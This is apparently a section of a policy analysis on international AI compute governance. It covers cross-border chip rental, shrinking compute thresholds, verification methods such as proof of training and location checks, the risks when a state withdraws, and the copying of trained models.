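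Foreign control of data centres is common. Richardson and colleagues reviewed 775 projects outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56%. These figures are rough because the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity and could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment.

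Hawkins and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted the sites of nine large cloud providers. Only 33 countries had sites with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. If a country counts as sovereign only when a domestic company runs the data centre, the list shrinks to the United States, China and a few European countries. The count left out smaller local providers, which might lengthen the list a little. Most other countries buy their computing from abroad, and the World Bank puts the American share of global cloud exports at 87%.

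A larger deal in Malaysia has even looser national ties. Aolani, a cloud company, planned to install about 36,000 B200 chips there for ByteDance's use, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani's investors include a Singapore venture capital firm, and its holding company is in the Cayman Islands. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* explains that this was legal because American rules at the time mainly governed where chips went, not who used their computing power. The rule of November 2026 closes much of that gap, but it depends on American power over chip sales.

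Rented chips cause the most trouble for opt-in membership, because the states connected to one data centre may have accepted different obligations. Norway has promised to apply the full obligations of the Council of Europe's AI convention to companies, Britain has not declared what it will do, and Singapore has not signed. The convention's research exemption might cover the training run anyway. A pooled body would at least apply one rule to all its members.

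The most practical remedy is to make the company that runs the data centre responsible for knowing who uses it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes using compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrows the rule that banks must find out who really owns an account. As Ansari describes the scheme, a provider would check a customer's ownership, add up its chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a threshold. It would not need to see the customer's code or data.

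A customer could still split its work among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could disguise a training run as large as the one for BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Providers would therefore have to report to a common register. Members would give up some sovereignty, because Norway would have to disclose which foreign companies rent machines on its territory, and Britain would have to police what its companies do in other countries. The register would also hold a lot of commercially sensitive information.

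### Falling compute requirements

Regulators set compute thresholds because they cannot easily predict what a model will be able to do. A threshold becomes a worse guide to capability as better algorithms and training data let engineers build equally capable models with less compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured this effect in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Some of the same researchers got higher estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combined many different tests, so a factor of 6 a year is a reasonable fast case.

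The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today.

| Years from now | If the requirement falls 3 times a year | If it falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

A developer with 10,000 H100s, each running at 40% of its rated 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, needs about a month to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. After three years of gains in training efficiency at the slower rate, 1,000 of the same chips could train an equally capable model in 11 days. At the faster rate, 100 chips would need about two weeks, and a regulator might never notice so few.

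These rates are averages over many models and may not hold for every capability. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured improvement appears only in large models. If so, small developers may gain less than the table implies.

Proposals differ on whether a compute threshold should rise or fall. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield also expects his threshold to rise, while Scher and colleagues expect equally capable models to need less compute and would let officials lower theirs. They disagree because their thresholds serve different purposes. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced developers has to rise with the frontier, or it will soon cover hundreds of ordinary models,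 while one meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to fall as that capability comes to require less compute.

Developers can also stay below a threshold without any new discovery. Ansari lists several methods:

- A developer can fine-tune an existing model, which usually takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it.
- It can train a large model, keep it private, and use its answers to teach a smaller one. Engineers call this distillation.
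- It can let a finished model spend more compute on each answer, which improves the results without adding to the training total.

The drift is worst for opt-in membership, because states can take years to accept a new limit. Over two years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 9 at the slower rate and 36 at the faster one. Even over ten months, the time the Montreal Protocol's parties waited for their 1992 adjustment to take effect, it would fall by a factor of 2.5 to 4.5.

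Members therefore need to let someone change the number without waiting for every parliament. The European Commission can already amend the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend to six. Stauffacher would have the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review his threshold on a fixed schedule. To remove the delay, the panel's number would also have to bind members unless enough of them voted against it. Under the US–China draft, the Director-General can cut a limit the same day.

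If the body can lower the compute limit on its own, a government could find one of its universities breaking a limit that no national official had approved. Each cut would also affect more harmless work. Ansari cites researchers who warn that a threshold low enough to stop attacks with small AI systems would disrupt many ordinary academic and business projects. Members might accept this delegated power more readily if cuts below a set floor needed their consent. But systems using less compute than the floor could eventually have dangerous capabilities too.

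### Seeing what the chips compute

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre much as they would count fuel rods in a reactor, but it is harder to find out what the chips are being used for. The same chips can train a banned model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather, and they look the same from the outside whichever task they are running.

In April 2026 Ansari assessed 20 hardware-based methods for governing compute and rated how close each was to use. His ratings come from published research, so companies or intelligence agencies may have secretly got further. The main ones are:

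| Readiness | Method | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long |
| Usable now | Power meters | Signs of a large cluster at work |
| Usable now | Visits by inspectors | A count of the chips, and a look at the equipment |
| Within reach | Chip register | A record of each chip from factory to scrapyard |
| Within reach | Location checks | Evidence of roughly where a chip is |
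| Needs research | Counters built into chips | The number of operations performed |
| Needs research | Proof of training | Evidence that a run matched its description |
| Speculative | Joint authorisation | A run that cannot start until several governments approve it |

Existing methods of detecting AI training work best when the operator cooperates. In one study, software used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the work. Power readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often they would lead to a false alarm.

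Location checks are more promising. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Proof of training would come closest to showing what a cluster had done. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between them. An inspector later picks one interval, repeats that part of the training and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. This can confirm that a declared run took place as described, but the inspector must also check that the remaining chips were not used for something else.

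Sampling could make that second check manageable. Suppose a state has 100,000 registered chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned run. If inspectors examine the logs of 300 chips chosen at random, or 0.3% of the total, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one that was used in the run.

But this works only if the logs are accurate and the register is complete. Two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's latest generation of chips, which the United States bans from sale to China, in a Shanghai data centre, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The site is tied to Huang, who founded Megaspeed, the Singapore company already suspected of diverting chips. Chips like these would not be on the register, so no sample drawn from it would include them.

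Members will also worry about their secrets. An inspector who can repeat part of a training run can learn how a company trains its models, and a data centre may also do military work. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. One compromise he describes repeats the sampled training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, so the data never enters the inspectors' computers. Another uses a sealed area of the chip that runs an agreed check and outputs only the result. Ansari says this does not yet work across many chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands.

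The chips also don't need perfect protection against tampering. A government laboratory could probably alter a few by hand, but altering thousands would be far too slow and expensive. Ansari argues that tampering only needs to leave marks that inspectors can find, as with the seals the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing is a more serious risk because it would affect every chip. China and the United States would each have good reason to fear such flaws in the other's chips.

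Informal coalitions are the least able to check their members' compute, because members have no right to enter each other's data centres. Each must rely on the others' word or on its own spies. An opt-in body can send inspectors, though a state with something to hide may decline the most intrusive inspections. Checking is easiest for a body that pools sovereignty, because it runs some of the machines itself.

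The best remedy available today is a chip register with resident inspectors. They could start with records and visits, then add proof of training once it works. Members would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable buildings for years and show them enough of a training run to repeat parts of it. Governments accept similar inspections at nuclear plants, but inspecting a reactor reveals much less about its owner's commercial plans.

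### What a state keeps when it leaves

A state that leaves a compute agreement keeps the chips it bought as a member. Suppose it has 100,000 of them, about as many as one planned European gigafactory, each with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. If it uses them at 40% of that speed for 90 days, the total is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 30 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025. This cluster would reach that total in 145 days, assuming the departing state also had skilled engineers, good data and a run without serious failures. Leading developers have probably moved beyond Grok 4's scale since then, but a state could still get close to the frontier of mid-2025 within months of leaving.

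The other members could refuse to sell more chips to a state that withdrew, but that penalty would work slowly because the state's existing chips would keep running on local electricity. They would lose value over several years as they broke down and better ones appeared. If the state had to give three months' notice, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, the other members would have about as long to respond as its cluster would need for a very large training run.

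This problem is worst for opt-in membership, especially under a scheme like Belfield's that gives states chips in exchange for promises, because a state that withdraws keeps the chips but is no longer bound by its promises. A member of an informal coalition can leave even faster, but it usually promised less. Members of a pool may own machines jointly, so they can agree in advance to pay a departing state for its share, as Intelsat did, though the host of a shared machine could still seize it.

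Chips with expiring licences would deal with the problem most directly. Each chip would periodically need a new coded permission, and a state that left the body would stop receiving them. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. That might still be too fast, because at 1% the cluster in the example could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, three times the level at which Scher and colleagues' ban begins. Nobody has yet built a version that can resist a government that holds the chips.

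A member would give up more sovereignty under such a licence than under anything the nuclear agency has asked for. Whoever issued the permissions could shut down the computers that run a country's banks and hospitals as well as its AI laboratories. Ansari rates remote shutdown as politically speculative for this reason. Requiring a majority of governments to approve a shutdown would limit the power of the United States, but nobody has worked out the design in detail.

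Renting is a simpler alternative that needs no new hardware. If members rented chips located in other members' countries, a state that left would immediately lose access. But it would also depend on those countries while it was a member. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A government that remembers this may insist on having chips at home.

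### Models that leave the membership

An agreement can restrict who trains a model and still fail to limit who obtains it, because a trained model is easy to copy. A file of 700 gigabytes, roughly the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, takes less than two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection.

Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. Their proposed treaty would ban new training runs of that size, but anyone can already download both models. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and DeepSeek-R1 fits on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the treaty would leave unmonitored. A state outside the treaty could use either model without importing many chips, and so could a small group inside a member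 state.

Models can also be stolen. Belfield, citing RAND research, wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or insiders from stealing a model, let alone a foreign state. Ansari notes that the largest models take up terabytes, which may make an unauthorised transfer easier to spot. Distillation avoids that risk of detection because an outsider needs only the model's answers, not the file. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

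Copying does the most damage to members of a pool that builds models together, because a leak from any one of them gives everyone the model they all paid for. A supplier coalition controls chips, but its export licences can't stop people from copying a model file that is already public.

The strongest protection is to keep the most capable models in a few secure data centres and let members use them over the internet. Developers would have to pass a safety test before publishing a model for download. The test would not remove models already in circulation, so it matters most for models that would give users a dangerous new capability.

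Members could then use a model but not possess it, and the host could cut them off, as the United States did to foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. The restriction would also conflict with the bargain Stauffacher offers developing countries, which relies on open models that any country can adapt. He could exempt models below his threshold, but then the countries with the least compute would always receive less capable models.

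### What compute limits can still do

Supporters of compute limits can still reply that the largest training runs need huge clusters. Decentralised training, in which computers in different places share the work over ordinary internet connections, is much smaller in scale. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way. One such model, INTELLECT-1, was trained on about a trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. That takes roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than one eight-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Decentralised runs are growing, but Ansari thinks it is unclear whether they can keep up with the frontier.

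Better algorithms do not remove the advantage of a large cluster either, because its owner can use them too. Companies would not spend so much on large clusters if small ones were enough. ByteDance can download the best open models for free and employs skilled researchers, yet it sought 36,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips in Malaysia. Aolani, which agreed to supply them, said in October 2026 that it planned to expand its Malaysian capacity from about 80 megawatts to as much as 580 by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).

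Compute also limits how many people can use a model, even a copied one. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token, and 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day. Serving them would require 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day, which would take almost 6,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. Real services rarely use their chips that efficiently, and AI agents that work for hours use many more tokens. A state cut off from advanced chips could therefore run a copied model for its intelligence service much more easily than for its whole economy.

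The reply is convincing for economic and military competition, where scale matters, but weaker for a danger that needs only one user. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon does not need 6,000 chips, and a limit on large clusters would not stop them once a capable model was public.

Compute limits mainly delay that kind of danger. If a capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, a 10²⁵ FLOP run could produce it in about three and a half years at the slower rate of improvement, or just over two at the faster one. Governments could use those years to improve vaccines and secure their computer networks. They would have less time if someone copied the first model.

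The table compares how each problem affects the three kinds of membership.

| Problem | Opt-in membership | Pooled sovereignty | Informal coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented across borders | Hit hardest: host, operator and user may have accepted different rules | One rule for all members, but outsiders may still rent | The largest member may fill gaps with its own law |
| Falling compute requirements | Hit hardest: each new limit waits for consent | A common body can change the limit for everyone | Members can act fast, but not always together |
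| Hidden use of chips | States with secrets may refuse inspection | Members can inspect the machines they share | Hit hardest: nobody has a right to inspect |
| Withdrawal | Hit hardest: the promise ends and the chips stay | Members can buy out a share, but a host may seize machines | A member can leave at once, but had promised little |
| Copied models | Outsiders can run models that members trained | Hit hardest: one leak gives away what all members paid for | Chip controls do not cover published files |
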